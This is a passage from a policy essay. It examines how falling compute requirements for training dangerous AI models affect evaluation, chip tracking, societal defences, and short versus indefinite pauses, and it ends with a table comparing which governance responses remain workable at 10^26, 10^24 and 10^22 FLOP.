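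These checks work only on models that the evaluators know about. Peter Barnett warns that without a view into AI development, officials might not know that a dangerous model existed even after its release. An evaluator at Anthropic can't test a model that somebody else is training on 100 chips in a shipping container. But the evaluator might see Anthropic discover a method that makes such small runs dangerous, and could warn the government before other people copied it. To give that warning, evaluators would have to measure how little compute a given ability takes, as well as how capable the best model is.

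### Preparing society's defences

If dangerous models will eventually be cheap to train, governments can prepare for them while only a few developers have them. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, as algorithms and hardware improved. It also expected frontier models to become so expensive that only a handful of companies could afford to train them.

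Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given ability, but also lets the leaders get more out of the compute they already have. Suppose one developer can afford 10^27 FLOP and another 10^24. A tenfold gain in efficiency helps both equally, and the first still has a thousand times as much compute. The leaders therefore tend to discover a new danger first, and can use their models to build defences before anyone else catches up.

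CNAS's projection puts a developer with a thousandth of a leader's budget five years behind. The delay is more likely to be months, because followers can build on the leaders' models. That can be enough time to repair widely used software, but it is very little time to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

Defences would help against dangerous AI from any source, including a computing cluster that inspectors had missed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If so, society may have longer to adapt than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest. This is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, because someone who wants to release a pathogen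 doesn't have to wait for businesses to reorganise around AI.

Byrnes doubts that the owners of the strongest systems would use them to protect everybody. This objection is stronger for some threats than for others. Software companies lose customers when attackers break into their products, so they have a reason to pay for repairs. Few companies would profit from protecting whole populations against a pandemic that might never come, so governments would have to pay for that protection well in advance.

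The leaders' advantage also depends on having the same methods as everyone else. If a small group discovered a brain-like learning algorithm first, the leaders' extra compute would give them no warning. The leaders could overtake the group once they learned the method, but by then the group might already have a dangerous model.

### The case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett and Peter Barnett both start from the fact that dangerous models will take less and less compute to train. Peter Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now so that they can restrain AI later. Matthew Barnett concludes that they should not try to restrain it indefinitely, because enforcement would eventually require intrusive surveillance worldwide.

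A pause has to stop anyone who owns enough chips to train a dangerous model. If training takes 10^26 FLOP, inspectors can concentrate on owners of about 8,000 or more H100s, the number needed to finish within a year. At 10^24 FLOP, they have to watch owners of 80 or more, including many companies and universities. At 10^22 FLOP, a single H100 is enough, as are about ten gaming cards in a private home. If chips get cheaper, more people could afford each of these clusters. An indefinite pause has no end date, so it has to work even if training takes only 10^22 FLOP.

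A ban on research, if it worked, would stop the compute needed to train dangerous AI from falling, so inspectors could keep looking for clusters of the same size. Governments would then be watching researchers more closely than computers. They would have to do it successfully for decades, since one leaked discovery could permanently lower the compute that inspectors had to look for. Matthew Barnett's argument is hard to answer on that timescale.

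This argument is much weaker against a short pause. Even if training requirements kept falling threefold a year, a two-year pause that began when a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train would end when it took about 10^25, and inspectors would still be looking for clusters of roughly 900 H100s. Avoiding a pause might not prevent surveillance either. Once ten gaming cards could train a dangerous model, governments would have the same reason to watch people who owned them, whether or not there had been a pause.

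### What still works as the requirement falls

The table assumes that training a dangerous model takes at least the stated amount of compute with the best methods available to the person training it. Each H100 count is the number of H100s that could finish the training in a year.

| Response | 10^26 FLOP (8,000 H100s) | 10^24 FLOP (80 H100s) | 10^22 FLOP (one H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training and research | Can work if the major powers take part | Need a nearly complete register of chips and an effective research ban | Limits on training mostly fail |
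| Plan A | Can work while the requirement stays near this level | Too many untracked clusters for a long pause | Fails |
| Limits on ability | Cover most developers who could train such a model | Cover known developers and miss hidden ones | Miss most people who could train such a model |
| Stronger defences | Help, and there is time to build them | Help if governments started early | Help, and are the main protection left |
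| Indefinite pause | Enforceable at first | Requires inspecting many ordinary organisations | Requires inspecting homes |

At 10^26 FLOP, governments can combine all these measures except the indefinite pause, which would have to continue past that level. A limit on models' abilities is especially practical at this level because the developers are few and well known. It also lets governments respond to a dangerous model that falls below a compute threshold.

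If dangerous AI takes 10^24 FLOP to train, the outcome depends on how many chips are missing from the register. Cloud companies and factory records could still reveal most projects, and MIRI's proposed ban on larger runs might prevent most of the danger. But a single hidden cluster could be enough for a catastrophe, so governments would also need good defences, which take years to build.

If dangerous AI could be trained with 10^22 FLOP, the best way to prevent its training would be to keep the method secret. This might be possible for a while if a large laboratory discovered the method and told the government before publishing anything. It would be almost impossible if thousands of people had reached that level of efficiency together through gradual, public improvements to language models.

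Chip tracking and limits on cluster size could still work if Cannell is right about memory, because even a run of 10^22 FLOP would then need about 1,250 H100s. Limits on total computation would not work.
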